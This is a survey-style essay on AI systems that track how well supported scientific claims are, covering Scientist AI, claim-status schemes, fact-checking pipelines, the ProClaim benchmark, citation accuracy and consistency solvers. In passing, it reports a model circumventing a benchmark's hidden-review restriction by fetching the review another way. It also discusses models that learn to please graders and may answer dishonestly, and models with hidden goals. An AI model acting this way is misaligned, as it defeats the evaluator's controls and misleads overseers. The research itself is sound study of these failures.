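Separating reports from facts makes this calculation possible but does not perform it. The records in the Scientist AI include the source, venue and time of each statement, but the proposal does not require them to include whom the writer copied. The Predictor would have to infer that from dates, wording and citations. Forethought's provenance tracing, which follows citations back to their origin, could supply some of this information.

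Fornasiere and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an internet flooded with the sentence "The Earth is flat." An ordinary model would learn to repeat the claim, but a model trained on the rewritten data would mainly learn about the people who write it.

### What the authors prove and what they assume

Bengio and colleagues call an answer honest if it reflects the posterior and serves no other aim. An honest answer can still be wrong. If a company had hidden a drug's unfavorable trials, the posterior probability that the drug works might be too high, and a perfectly trained Predictor would give that same probability.

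The authors prove that the share of users' questions on which the Predictor is overconfident approaches zero as training continues. With a tolerance of 0.1, the Predictor is overconfident if it answers above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9, or below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1. The proof takes only a few lines because they assume the hard part, that the Predictor's answers approach the posterior on nearly all the questions users ask.

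Another result limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose released answers raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a set limit. At every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar scores on the training objective. C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Nobody can calculate either number directly in practice. The argument for both being small is that causing great harm would take many coordinated errors, and training doesn't reward coordinating them.

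This theorem is about hidden goals. LawZero acknowledges in its summary of the work that the theorem does not cover one-off honest mistakes, which are the main worry for a reader who wants to know whether a particular claim is well supported.

The case for accuracy depends on further assumptions. The data must eventually reveal as much about the world's causes as observation can, the system must be able to express a correct model, and the network must learn the intended meaning of plain statements.

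Tracking status depends most on the assumption that the best explanations of what people say usually involve the facts. The authors argue that a single fact, such as a compound having a certain property, can explain reports by many chemists in many settings, while an explanation based only on what chemists like to say would have to account for each setting separately. This argument is convincing where the reports go back to measurements. It is weaker where a whole field shares an untested expectation, because a textbook they all learned from would also be a simple explanation.

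In mathematics, the ideal posterior gives probability 1 to anything that follows from the axioms, whether or not anyone has proved it. It would have given 1 to the Riemann hypothesis long before the proof of November 2026, while a real Predictor with limited computing power might have given it only 0.9. Because the ideal posterior gives theorems and provable conjectures the same probability, the system has to record separately which claims have been proved.

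The largest gap is that Bengio and colleagues state what the rewritten data must look like but give no algorithm for producing them. Some cases are hard to classify even by hand. They give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, although it is not a single measurement, computation or proof. Elsewhere they treat published scientific theories as communication acts, but let the designers give some scientific statements factual meaning. So someone would have to decide which theories are established before the system could help with that question.

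A trial result is also hard to classify, because it is a measurement to the team that ran the trial but a report to everyone else. If the program stores it as a measurement, the system treats it as certain, because a Bayesian posterior gives probability 1 to the data it is conditioned on, so no later evidence could expose the result as fabricated. If the program stores it as a report, the system can doubt it but has fewer facts to reason from. The paper predicts that rewriting errors will be rare and recommends data checks and more frequent abstention. It also concedes that an attack on the rewriting program could still succeed.

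### Progress and objections

LawZero is still building the system. On July 27, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. MATS's *LawZero*, a page from a program that pairs junior researchers with mentors, lists projects on the rewriting step and on estimating uncertainty. In November, Be Giant still described the Scientist AI as under construction.

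Bengio and colleagues suggest several tests for a working version. Three would test whether the network has learned the intended meaning of plain statements. Researchers could ask about the same claim in plain form and as a report, and check that the answers differ when they should. They could translate or paraphrase a question and see whether the probability changes. They could also ask for plain judgments in fields where the training data contained almost only reports. To test the assumption about facts and explanations, researchers could inspect a sample of the Explainer's proposals and check that the answers about a claim and about reports of it are consistent across contexts.

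Any plan that trains a model to give true answers is open to the objection that the model may not learn to give honest ones. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthful answers, which match the world, from honest ones, which match the model's own best guess. Developers cannot see a model's beliefs directly, so they reward true answers and hope to get honest ones. The model may still answer dishonestly in situations unlike those it trained on. For example, it might have learned to predict which answer a grader would mark as true. Those answers would look the same as honest ones until a question came up that graders usually get wrong.

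The Scientist AI addresses part of this problem. Its Explainer must write its intermediate reasoning as sentences, its Predictor assigns each sentence a probability, and training penalizes inconsistent probabilities. An explanation that sounds good but does not support the answer should therefore score badly. Bengio and colleagues accept that this method does not cover beliefs encoded in the network in a form that no sentence expresses.

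### Recording more than a probability

Even a perfect Predictor would attach only a number to each claim, which leaves out much of what people need to know. Google's Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents that proposes hypotheses, suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. In laboratory tests, some of them worked against leukemia cells. Suppose a system gives 0.3 to the claim that one of these drugs helps patients. A store of communication acts could add that the four articles about the drug are all based on one experiment. Three other schemes record different kinds of information.

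Vitali (2026), in *From Knowledge to Conjectures*, offers a logic for reasoning from a conjecture without adding it to the facts. He writes □p for "p holds under the conjecture" and adopts the rule that if p is a fact, then □p, which carries facts over into every conjecture. He leaves out the reverse rule, that □p implies p, so assuming a conjecture never makes it a fact.

The logic only works if some claims are, for now, neither true nor false. If every claim were already one or the other, people could conjecture only what was already true, because whenever p was false, the fact "not p" would carry over into the conjecture and contradict p.

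With this logic, one team could assume that the leukemia drug helps patients and work out what a clinical trial should find. Another could assume that it works only on cells in a dish. Both would use the same laboratory results without adding their assumptions to them. The Scientist AI can also reason from an assumption, because each question comes with a context. But a stored 0.3 doesn't show what would follow if the claim were true.

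Vitali adds an operation, settle(p), that turns a conjecture into a fact. Mathematicians have long proved theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". In Vitali's terms, the conclusions of those theorems hold under a conjecture. If the hypothesis had a verified proof, settling it would make those conclusions facts as well.

The logic has no degrees of support, so it treats a claim with ten good trials behind it and a claim with none as equally open. Its conjectures also never change the facts they start from. Keeping those facts fixed suits mathematics, where a checked proof is rarely found wrong, better than medicine, where a later trial can overturn an accepted finding.

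A status field is a label that software stores beside a claim and updates as evidence arrives. It is most useful in systems that run their own research and have to decide what to do next. Yang, Yin and Wu (2026), in *Discovery Foundation Models*, describe one such system, Zetema, which records the state of its research and can branch or return to an earlier point. They separate progress that outside evidence has confirmed from the history of alternatives, tests and failures that led to it. Neither a model's confidence nor agreement among its parts is enough to confirm a claim. A status field can therefore mark a claim as unconfirmed even when the model's confidence in it is 0.99.

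Suppose two explanations of how the leukemia drug kills cells predict the same number of dead cells, and the system gives each 0.5. Counting more cells will never show which is right, but researchers can't tell that from the 0.5. If the system also had a field reading "current measurements cannot distinguish these", they would know to try a different experiment.

Fields can also record what a negative result casts doubt on. If the next experiment finds that the drug has no effect, the drug may be useless, but the measurement may also be faulty or someone may have departed from the protocol. A system that stores only a probability that the drug works can lower that probability, while one with status fields can mark the drug's effect as contested and the measurement as suspect, and repeat the measurement before giving up on the drug.

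Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, ties status to the wording that the evidence permits. A claim in this scheme has four parts: a hypothesis, the strength of the assertion, the conditions under which it applies, and whether the writer presents it as possible, supported, demonstrated and so on. Evidence "licenses" a claim if the support it gives covers what the claim requires. Li judges support on seven aspects:

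- how directly the test bears on the claim
- whether the test was independent of the system that proposed the claim
- whether others can reproduce the result
- the size of the effect
- whether the evidence identifies a cause
- whether the result applies elsewhere
- any failures or counterexamples

If the support falls short, the author can gather more evidence, weaken the claim or narrow its conditions. Li provides a ladder of seven levels as a template. Applied to the leukemia drug, it would look roughly like this:

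| Level | Evidence needed | Permitted wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fits the literature and is plausible | "The system proposed this drug as a candidate" |
| 1 | Tests on a computer, with suitable comparisons | "A model predicts that the drug kills leukemia cells" |
| 2 | A controlled experiment | "The drug killed leukemia cells in our experiment" |
| 3 | An independent laboratory or dataset | "Independent tests support the result" |
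| 4 | Interventions that isolate the cause | "The drug kills the cells by blocking this protein" |
| 5 | Replication under varied conditions | "The drug kills cells of these types of leukemia" |
| 6 | Evidence of safety and benefit in use | "The drug can treat this leukemia" |

Li's summary of the Co-Scientist result corresponds to level 2. At that level, a writer can say that selected drugs worked against particular leukemia cells in the laboratory, but not that the system discovered new treatments. A writer can't tell from a probability of 0.3 for "the drug helps patients" which weaker sentence to use. Even a high probability doesn't always justify the stronger wording, since nobody may call an unproved conjecture a theorem, however likely it is.

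In medicine, GRADE already ties wording to evidence with phrases such as "may reduce" and "probably reduces". Li extends the idea to what a title, figure or press release implies, since a paper's headline can suggest something stronger than the text supports even when every sentence is accurate. Li estimates that much of the evidence from AI science systems is around levels 1 to 3, but public descriptions of it can drift up to levels 4 to 6.

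Claims about the robotic laboratory A-Lab went too far even though the evidence came from real experiments. People widely repeated that it had discovered 43 new materials. After a correction to the original paper and further discussion, Li says that A-Lab demonstrated an automated way to propose, make and analyze target compounds. Calling them new materials would require confirming what the samples were, searching databases for earlier examples and getting an independent review. Li leaves each field to set these requirements, which would have to be written down before a program could check whether to allow the word "discovered".

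## Finding the evidence for and against a claim

A program has to find the evidence about a claim before it can check whether that evidence justifies the word "discovered". Most systems that do this follow the same six steps. They split a text into claims, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, search for sources, label each source as for or against the claim, combine the labels, and then either give a verdict or abstain.

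### One sentence, six steps

Suppose the travel article recommends compression stockings for long flights and adds, "They prevent clots and save lives." The nine trials support the first claim, at least for silent clots, but not the second, because nobody in them died. A system that checks the sentence as a whole may find the evidence on clots and accept both claims. *When Verification Fails* (2026) tested models on compound claims in which the evidence supports the most prominent part but not the whole claim. Models that did almost perfectly on older tests consistently accepted too many of these. Different instructions made them stricter or more lenient, but no better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones.

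A reader who sees "They save lives" on its own can't know what saves lives. A checkable version is "Travelers who wear compression stockings on long flights are less likely to die than travelers who do not." *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that rewrites medical conclusions in this way. Language models split each sentence into single facts, fill in missing subjects, comparisons and conditions, and remove irrelevant or repeated facts. Two doctors checked 469 of these facts and judged 96.4% faithful to the source and 96.0% complete, so about one in 25 still lacked something a reader would need. The typical error changes the claim's meaning. For example, if the program expanded "clots" to "silent clots", the new claim would match the trials perfectly, but the article never made it.

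Searches for sources often fail because scientists and the public use different words. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found this to be the main problem with social-media posts about climate, whose slang and hashtags share few keywords with scientific papers. Similarly, a search for "clots" can miss a trial that reports "thrombosis".

Missing one important source can lead an AI system to a bad answer. Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, had AI agents answer 65 medical questions taken from new Cochrane reviews. Their answers failed 2.3% of the time when they had read the review and 29.8% of the time when they had never found it. Questions with hard-to-find reviews might also be harder to answer, but the gap in scores remained large when Gumus compared runs on the same question.

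For each source, the system then records whether it supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. One common tool is a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates the probability that one text implies another, contradicts it or is neutral toward it. Many systems use a general language model instead. Either can label a source as refuting a claim when the source gives no evidence either way. For example, the nine trials in which nobody died are neutral on whether stockings save lives, but a model could count them all as refutations. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* found that about 30% of a sample of errors on a set of climate change claims confused "refutes" with "not enough information".

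*LLMpedia* (2026) checks encyclopedia entries written by a language model. Its checker may label a claim "refuted" only if the evidence states something incompatible with it. If the evidence doesn't address the claim, the checker must label it "insufficient". Without this rule, according to the paper, a checker would overstate the share of false claims.

The next step, combining the stances, can lose information that the labels captured correctly. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes a system that scored every retrieved sentence with an NLI model, then ignored "neutral" and compared only "implies" with "contradicts". For one medical claim, 97% of the probability was "neutral", 1.65% was "implies" and 1.35% was "contradicts". With "neutral" ignored, "implies" had a 55% share, just over the system's 52% threshold, so the system answered "support".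 All three general language models in the study got this example right. Of 1,025 claims with too little evidence for a verdict, the system labeled 978 "support" or "contradict".

*CoVer* (2026) keeps more of this information. A language model gives each piece of evidence a stance and several quality scores, with low scores for text that only repeats a rumor. Ordinary software removes the weak items and resolves conflicts by a fixed rule. A language model then decides whether the remaining evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or is insufficient. Some step has to consider the evidence together because, as *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) points out, scoring passages one at a time cannot reveal an unresolved conflict or a missing link in an argument.

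The right response to "stockings save lives" is to abstain, and systems have been bad at abstaining. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), no system in the second round of AVeriTeC, a fact-checking contest, scored above 0.1 on claims with too little evidence or conflicting evidence. The paper also cites an experiment by Joren and colleagues in which large models tended to answer even when the evidence was insufficient, while small ones abstained or made mistakes even when it was sufficient.

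### ProClaim

In a finished system, it is hard to tell which step caused a success or a failure. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProClaim, an agent that lets researchers change one part at a time, and tests it on ProClaim-eval, a set of 718 claims from five expert-maintained databases.

| Database | What each claim says | Supported | Refuted |
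|---|---|---|---|
| SIGNOR | One protein directly activates or inhibits another | 38 | 63 |
| ConnectomeDB | Two proteins interact outside the cell, one as a signal and one as its receptor | 184 | 121 |
| ExTRI | A protein directly switches a gene on or off | 49 | 76 |
| NUBASE | An atomic nucleus has a long-lived excited state with a given half-life | 77 | 8 |
| NASA Exoplanet Archive | An object is a planet orbiting a given star | 55 | 47 |

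The databases do not contain verdicts on such claims, so the researchers derived the verdicts from the curators' records. A planet counts as supported if astronomers confirmed it in 2024 or later and at least two publications back it. It counts as refuted if the archive lists it as refuted or as a false positive. In ConnectomeDB, the refuted claims are interactions from the 2020 release that curators later rejected for a stated reason. The researchers also created some refuted SIGNOR claims by changing "activates" to "inhibits" or the reverse. From most of the databases, they removed claims that a small language model could answer from memory, so that a system would have to search.

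ProClaim works in rounds. The main agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes short programs that search the scientific literature. A smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, reads the papers and extracts relevant facts. ProClaim saves each fact, along with its source and a stance (support, refute or neutral), in a file called the evidence state. Because this file is outside the agent's prompt, facts from the first round do not get lost as the prompt grows.

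A separate program, the judge, then gives the evidence state a score between 0 and 1. If the score is at least 0.8, the agent stops and gives its verdict. Otherwise it searches for whatever is missing, for up to four rounds.

### When missing support counts as refutation

Simpler methods did poorly on the 406 claims from SIGNOR and ConnectomeDB. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 one abstract that experts had chosen as the reference for each claim, its verdicts matched the database 60.3% of the time. With five abstracts from an ordinary search instead, agreement fell to 52.2%. With no abstracts, it was about 55%. Answering "support" to every claim would have scored 54.7%. ProClaim reached about 79% on the same claims.

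Ai and colleagues attribute the low scores to the model answering "refute" too often. When the model found no explicit support in the few abstracts it had, it treated that as refutation. Abstracts often leave out interactions that the full papers document.

The instructions contributed to this because they required every system to answer "refute" either when evidence contradicts the claim or when a thorough search finds nothing to substantiate it. The model applied the second condition to only five abstracts, which do not amount to a thorough search. *LLMpedia*'s rule would have required "insufficient" in the same situation.

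Ai and colleagues defend their definition by analogy with hypothesis testing, where a claim carries the burden of proof. They use "refute" to mean that the evidence does not justify accepting the claim, which may still be true. That rule is reasonable for deciding what to add to a database, but in a record of how well supported claims are, readers need to tell claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that are still conjecture. If nobody had yet tested the leukemia drug in patients, a system following this rule would mark "the drug helps patients" as refuted after a thorough search, even though the claim is only a conjecture.

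### How ProClaim compares with other systems

The researchers compared ProClaim with several other systems. ReAct is a simple agent that keeps everything it reads in its prompt. FIRE is a fact-checker that searches until its model's reported confidence is high enough. PaperQA2 and OpenScholar answer questions from scientific papers. Claude Code and Codex are general-purpose agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. All of them ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the results for Codex reflect OpenAI's agent software, not its models. The table gives the percentage of claims on which each system agreed with the database, counting abstentions as disagreements.

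| System | SIGNOR | ConnectomeDB | ExTRI | NUBASE | NASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common label | 62 | 60 | 61 | 91 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 63 | 53 | 21 | 5 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with five abstracts | 66 | 48 | 60 | 13 | 36 |
| ReAct | 78 | 70 | 74 | 18 | 55 |
| FIRE | 75 | 50 | 73 | 8 | 70 |
| OpenScholar | 36 | 50 | 22 | 2 | 3 |
| PaperQA2 | 71 | 70 | 79 | 19 | 69 |
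| Claude Code | 83 | 74 | 82 | 22 | 55 |
| Codex | 86 | 74 | 79 | 19 | 57 |
| ProClaim | 80 | 78 | 72 | 52 | 66 |

Across all 718 claims, ProClaim agreed with the databases 73% of the time, while the two general agents, Claude Code and Codex, each agreed 68% of the time. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But both general agents did better than ProClaim on SIGNOR and ExTRI. Much of ProClaim's lead comes from NUBASE, where Claude Code abstained on 65% of the claims and Codex on 59%.

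Counting abstentions as errors favors systems that abstain less often. When they gave a verdict, ProClaim was right about 83% of the time, Claude Code 82% and Codex 79%, so most of ProClaim's advantage over Claude Code comes from abstaining less often. A curator who will check every answer might prefer more verdicts, while a patient might prefer more abstentions.

Even ProClaim scored only 52% on NUBASE. A program that always answered "support" would score 91%, but it would also accept every disproved state.

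ProClaim is also expensive. Its main agent processed between 600,000 and 1.2 million input tokens per claim, depending on the database, compared with 130,000 to 640,000 for Claude Code and about 2,000 for a model given five abstracts. Much of this input is the same text sent repeatedly, which Anthropic bills at a tenth of the usual price.

The more useful results come from tests of ProClaim's parts. On a sample of 200 claims, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same papers in different forms. Its answers matched the databases 65% of the time with abstracts, 70% with the full text where available, and 77% with extracted facts. A version of ReAct that received extracted facts but had no file to store them in reached 63%, while the full ProClaim system reached 77%. This supports designs that keep a separate record of claims and sources, which people can also inspect.

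The evidence that the judge helps is less clear. The judge is a small neural network trained on a different set of scientific claims. With it, ProClaim agreed with the databases on 77% of the sample, compared with 65% when the agent was told to use all four rounds. But averaged across the five databases, agreement was about 70% with a judge that returned random scores and 76% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. With only 40 claims per database, the advantage over Claude could be due to chance.

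The judge is also trained to treat evidence as sufficient if it is relevant and consistent, whether or not it is strong. In the training data, papers count as conflicting only if equal numbers support and refute the claim. Five papers for a claim and four against it would therefore count as sufficient evidence, although most readers would call the claim contested.

All these figures come from one model with its extended reasoning switched off, and Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5. The figures are therefore better evidence about which designs help than about how accurate current agents are.

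### Recognizing an open question

ProClaim-eval cannot measure whether a system recognizes an unsettled claim, because every claim in the set is labeled "support" or "refute". A system may answer "uncertain", but that answer is never correct. The researchers left out excited states whose existence NUBASE lists as uncertain, planets that NASA's archive flags as controversial, and candidates still awaiting a decision. Those entries would make a good test of this ability, since experts have already marked them as unsettled.

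Medicine has tests of this kind because Cochrane reviewers often conclude that the evidence is inadequate. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025), Polzak, Lozano and colleagues gave 24 models the studies behind 100 reviews and asked 284 questions about the effects of treatments. The possible answers were "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data". The best model, DeepSeek V3, got 62% right. On average, the models did worst when the correct answer was "uncertain effect", and they often chose a more definite answer that looked plausible.

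DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study supported the review's conclusion, but only 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack the skepticism of human reviewers, who may reject what weak studies appear to show. However, they used DeepSeek V3 itself to judge which conclusion each study supported, so part of the gap may reflect studies that are hard for this model to read. All 24 models are also more than a year old.

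The more recent *EvidenceAgentBench* tests whether agents use the GRADE wording, such as "may" for low-certainty evidence. The four agents nearly always named a certainty level within one step of the correct one, but their wording did not match the evidence in 19% to 33% of runs, depending on the agent. Typically, an agent called the evidence low-certainty and then wrote that the treatment "makes little or no difference", without "may". More than three quarters of the mismatched answers were too strong.

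The wording was wrong most often on low-certainty evidence (48% of runs) and moderate-certainty evidence (29%), where hedging matters most. The rate was 10% on high-certainty evidence and only 5% on very-low-certainty evidence, so the agents could express extreme doubt but had trouble with the levels in between. A second AI grader from another model family found almost the same overall rate of mismatches. However, Gumus wrote the grading criteria alone, and doctors have not finished reviewing them.

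In these runs, the agents usually found the Cochrane review that contained the answer. When Gumus hid the reviews and limited the search to earlier papers, average scores fell from between 0.84 and 0.90 to between 0.32 and 0.57. Some of the drop came from agents that ran out of messages before answering. Doubling the message limit narrowed the gap, but most of it remained.

Jung and colleagues found similar difficulties with commercial models on more than 9,000 questions from Cochrane reviews. They scored each answer with F1, which combines the share of the answer's facts that the review supports with the share of the review's conclusions that the answer includes. With the reviews hidden, the best system scored 0.337 out of 1. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got around the restriction by recalling a hidden review's ID and using it to fetch the review from another database. The scores are rough,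 because two experts who labeled the same facts agreed on only 69% of them. Still, these systems clearly find it much easier to report an existing assessment of the evidence than to produce one.

In mathematics and theoretical science, the available tests measure whether models can solve open problems, not whether they can identify which problems are open. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) has collected 12,151 open problems and tracks which of them researchers have solved. It marks 46% as "unassessed" instead of assuming that they are still open. In *OpenProblemBench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models 82 unsolved problems, and AI graders judged that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 14% on average. *OpenFrontiers* could also be used to test whether models can identify open problems, because it has 110 questions that stayed open into 2026 and now have solutions, and 90 that are still open.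 Researchers could mix them and ask a model for the status of each on a given date.

### Do cited sources support the sentences they are attached to?

AI research assistants write long reports with citations that usually link to relevant pages, but those pages often do not support the claims, so readers still have to check the evidence themselves. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports, fetched every cited page and used a language model to compare it with the sentence that cited it. For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic. The cited pages supported 39% of the claims for GPT-5 Mini, the lowest share, and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, the highest.

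This test scores a claim zero if the page contradicts it, if the page does not mention it, or if the checker is unsure, so errors of very different seriousness get the same score. The test also applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, although the citation may have been meant only for the last sentence.

Measurements from 2025 were more favorable. On the 100 research tasks in *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research produced the largest number of supported citations, about 111 per report, but its citations were less accurate than those of Perplexity's assistant. On DRACO, a 2026 test based on questions from Perplexity's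 users, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

Human authors make these errors too. Mogull analyzed 15 studies and estimated that 14.5% of citations in medical papers misrepresent their source, mostly in serious ways (cited in Samsonau, 2026, *sciwrite-lint*). The best assistants of 2025 did at least as well as that, while all the models that Onweller and colleagues tested did worse. The studies define errors so differently that we can't conclude assistants have become less accurate.

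Longer searches made the citations less accurate. Onweller and colleagues raised the number of times a model could use its search tools from 2 to 150. The share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the links remained just as relevant. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they combine many sources. ProClaim stores each fact with its source, which might reduce such errors.

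Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced where the errors begin in three open-source research systems, including Nvidia's AI-Q. In these systems, searcher agents collect material from the web, researcher agents write notes on it, and an orchestrator agent assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's output with the material it had received. AI-Q's searcher agents made mistakes in only 4% of the passages they copied from single pages, but in 62% of the sentences that summarized several pages. The researcher agents made mistakes in 71% of their sentences.

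Even so, 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the orchestrator, partly because many of the faulty notes never reached the report. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that nothing in its material supported. In the rest, the material supported the statement, but the orchestrator had relied on an uncited note, left out the citation or given an incomplete one. So if a cited page doesn't support a sentence, readers can't assume that the system invented the sentence.

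Two changes raised the share of properly supported sentences by about five percentage points: telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information, and giving it the original passages instead of the researchers' notes. These results depend on an automated method that matched human judgments on 76% of 50 sentences.

### Checking a manuscript

Writers can run similar checks on their own drafts. Samsonau's tool, sciwrite-lint, is named after linters, programs that flag likely mistakes in code. Some of its 23 checks compare parts of the manuscript with each other, such as the numbers in the text and tables. Others look up whether each cited paper exists and whether a journal has retracted it.

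To check a claim, sciwrite-lint downloads the cited paper if a free copy exists and selects the sections closest in meaning to the claim. It then uses a small language model, Qwen3 8B, to check whether those sections support the claim. If the result is no, the tool picks out the most relevant sentences and repeats the check with them. Everything runs on one consumer graphics card, so unpublished manuscripts stay private. Checking a paper with 50 references takes up to half an hour.

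Samsonau suggests that small models may suit this task better than large ones, because a large model that has absorbed the consensus might reject a new finding even when the cited paper reports it. This is still a hypothesis, but it shows that checking whether a source supports a sentence is different from checking whether the sentence is true.

In a test on 30 papers, sciwrite-lint found 67 of 68 errors that Samsonau had inserted. But these were broken citations and cross-references, which ordinary software can detect without judging evidence. Claude Sonnet reviewed 379 of the tool's warnings about the original text and judged 14% correct, 60% false and 26% unclear, or about four false alarms for every real problem. Most of the false alarms came from failed reference lookups, and Samsonau has since replaced that part of the program. The paper gives no separate error rate for checking whether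 a cited source supports a claim.

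## Checking whether a system's claims can all be true together

Two claims can contradict each other even when a source supports each one. A citation checker will miss the conflict because it compares each sentence only with the paper it cites. Finding the conflict requires a consistency test, which checks whether a set of claims can all be true together or, for probabilities, whether they obey the laws of probability. The test doesn't need expert judgments or known outcomes, so a system can run it on conjectures and forecasts that nobody can check yet. It is harder to determine how much passing the test counts as evidence that the claims are true.

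Language models often fail these tests, partly because training on text deals with one prediction at a time. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "When driving, it is not safe to drink", which a model learns to complete with "alcohol". The training objective doesn't directly require "alcohol" to become unlikely when the "not" is deleted. Models with only this stage of training did poorly on negation and mutually exclusive facts, and larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones.

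### Four statements about one drug

Suppose a system has answered several questions about the leukemia drug, and its record now contains four statements:

1. The drug blocks protein K.
2. Patients can take the drug as a pill.
3. Every drug that blocks protein K raises blood pressure.
4. The drug does not raise blood pressure.

Any two of these statements can be true together, so a program that compares them in pairs will find no contradiction. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true, checks all the statements together.

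The statements first have to be written as formulas. Let B stand for "the drug blocks protein K", P for "patients can take it as a pill" and R for "it raises blood pressure". The four statements become B, P, "if B then R" and "not R". Researchers call these formulas commitments, because anyone who asserts a statement has to accept its formula.

Three yes-or-no facts allow eight possible situations. Statements 1 and 2 leave only the two in which B and P are both true. Statement 3 rules out the one where R is false, and statement 4 rules out the one where R is true. No situation is left, so the statements cannot all be true. Thirty facts would allow more than a billion situations, but a solver follows the consequences of each formula and rules out large groups at once instead of checking situations one by one.

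To isolate the conflict, a program can remove one statement at a time and check whether the rest still conflict. They still conflict without statement 2, so the program leaves it out for good. Removing statement 1, 3 or 4 ends the conflict. These three are an unsatisfiable core, meaning a set of statements that conflict on their own. Many solvers can report a core directly.

Giving up any one of the three would restore consistency, but logic alone is no basis for choosing among them, so the program needs a rule for finding the least disruptive repair. It could protect earlier statements and change the newest, which would remove statement 4. Or it could give each statement a weight and give up as little weight as possible. With weights of 0.6, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, it would remove statement 1. If statement 4 came from a large trial and statement 1 from a computer prediction, protecting the earlier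 statements would discard the best evidence in the record.

### BeliefBank

Using a solver to correct a language model's stored answers goes back to *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), which drew on much older AI research about revising beliefs. A model called Macaw answered yes or no to simple sentences about 85 animals and plants, such as "A poodle is a dog", and gave a confidence for each answer. The researchers stored the answers in a file outside the model and supplied 2,612 rules, for example that dogs have tails and that no bird is a fish.

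Every answer and every rule had a weight. The solver looked for the set of true and false labels that minimized the total weight of overturned answers and broken rules, a task known as weighted MaxSAT (maximum satisfiability). It could overturn an answer when keeping it would break too many rules.

By the end of the test, the stored answers obeyed 96.0% of the applicable rules with the solver and 72.5% without it. The solver also raised accuracy, measured by F1, from 69.3 to 85.8 out of 100. The researchers also tried giving Macaw relevant stored answers before each new question. Together with the solver, this raised F1 slightly further, to 86.6.

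The solver helped because Macaw's mistakes were isolated errors that conflicted with a larger number of connected true answers. Macaw accepted about 98% of the true sentences, but only about 54% of the sentences it accepted were true. For instance, it accepted both that a pine is a plant and that a pine is a vertebrate. Macaw also accepted that a pine is a tree, so rejecting "plant" would have broken other rules, and the solver rejected "vertebrate" instead.

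The same mechanism can turn a correct answer into an error. Macaw correctly labeled "A rat is a cat" false, but it also labeled true the claims that rats catch mice and have tails. Several weak rules then supported "cat", and together they outweighed the strong rule against it. The solver changed the answer to "A rat is a cat", which made the record more consistent but less accurate.

The accuracy gain is probably also larger than it would be on independent facts. Kassner and colleagues labeled some sentences by hand and derived the other labels from their rules, so a system that enforces those rules has an advantage. In science, the rules are often in doubt, as statement 3 about the drug would be.

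### Questions about one case

Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) tested models on longer problems in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*. They wrote 390 case files, each containing premises about a situation such as a schedule or an investigation. For each file, they asked a model several related questions about whether the premises entail a statement, contradict it or leave it unknown.

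A language model then translates each answer into a formula. "Entailed" becomes the statement itself, "contradicted" becomes its denial, and "unknown" adds nothing. After each answer, a solver checks whether the premises and all the formulas so far can be true together. If they conflict, the solver returns a core and a language model proposes a repair. It first tries to change or weaken the newest answer, and withdraws earlier ones only if that fails. Among repairs that work, the program prefers the one that withdraws the fewest earlier answers, then one that keeps the newest answer's label, then the one with the simplest formula. After two failed attempts, the program changes the newest answer to "unknown", which removes its formula.

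For the model DeepSeek-R1, the share of answer sets whose answers could all be true together rose from 0.56 to 0.94. Across the five models that the researchers tested most fully, the average rose from 0.52 to 0.91. A lighter test on eight models gave final figures between 0.88 and 0.97. Accuracy on single questions rose much less, from 0.77 to 0.81 on average.

Improving accuracy on individual questions does not ensure that the answers are consistent with each other. When DeepSeek-R1 answered each question 20 times and a program took the majority answer, accuracy reached 0.86, slightly above the 0.85 achieved with the solver and repairs, but only 63% of the answer sets were consistent.

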